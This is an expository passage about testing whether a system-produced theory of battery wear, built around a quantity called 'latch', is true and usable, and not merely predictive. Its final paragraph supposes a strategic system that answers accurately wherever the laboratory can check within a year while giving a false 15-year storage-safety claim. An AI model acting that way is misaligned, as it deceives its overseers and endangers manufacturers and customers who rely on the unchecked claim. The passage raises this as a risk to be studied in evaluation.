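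Suppose the theory's predictions are off by 6% on average, the statistical model's by 7% and the old rule's by 40%. The program evidently predicts the lifetimes of such cells well, and a manufacturer could use it to sort them. But the statistical model does nearly as well without using latch, so the result gives little reason to believe in latch.

A better test would check something that only the theory predicts. If latch drains away at rest, cells that rest half charged for a day after every 50 cycles should last longer, say 1,900 cycles instead of 1,400. The old rule predicts no change, and the statistical model was fitted to data with no rested cells. The laboratory assigns cells to the two treatments at random. If the rested cells last about 1,900 cycles, the chemists have learned that resting makes cells last longer, and the theory has predicted the size of an effect that the other methods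 did not predict.

They can also test whether the written theory is useful without the program by giving only the theory to a second group of chemists and asking them to predict the outcome of a new charging pattern. If the chemists get it right, people can use the theory themselves. If only the program can make good predictions, those predictions may not depend on the written theory.

Even if all these tests succeed, the chemists will not know whether latch is a real physical quantity, because a theory with different terms could give the same numbers. They also will not know whether the theory holds for batteries with another chemistry, which may wear out for other reasons.

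Suppose the theory also implies that cells in storage will remain safe for 15 years. The laboratory can heat some cells to age them faster, but it then has to assume that heat has the same effect as time. If the system can act strategically, it could have given accurate answers wherever the laboratory could check them within a year, and a false one about storage. A manufacturer that offered a 15-year guarantee because the other claims had proved accurate would be relying on an untested claim.
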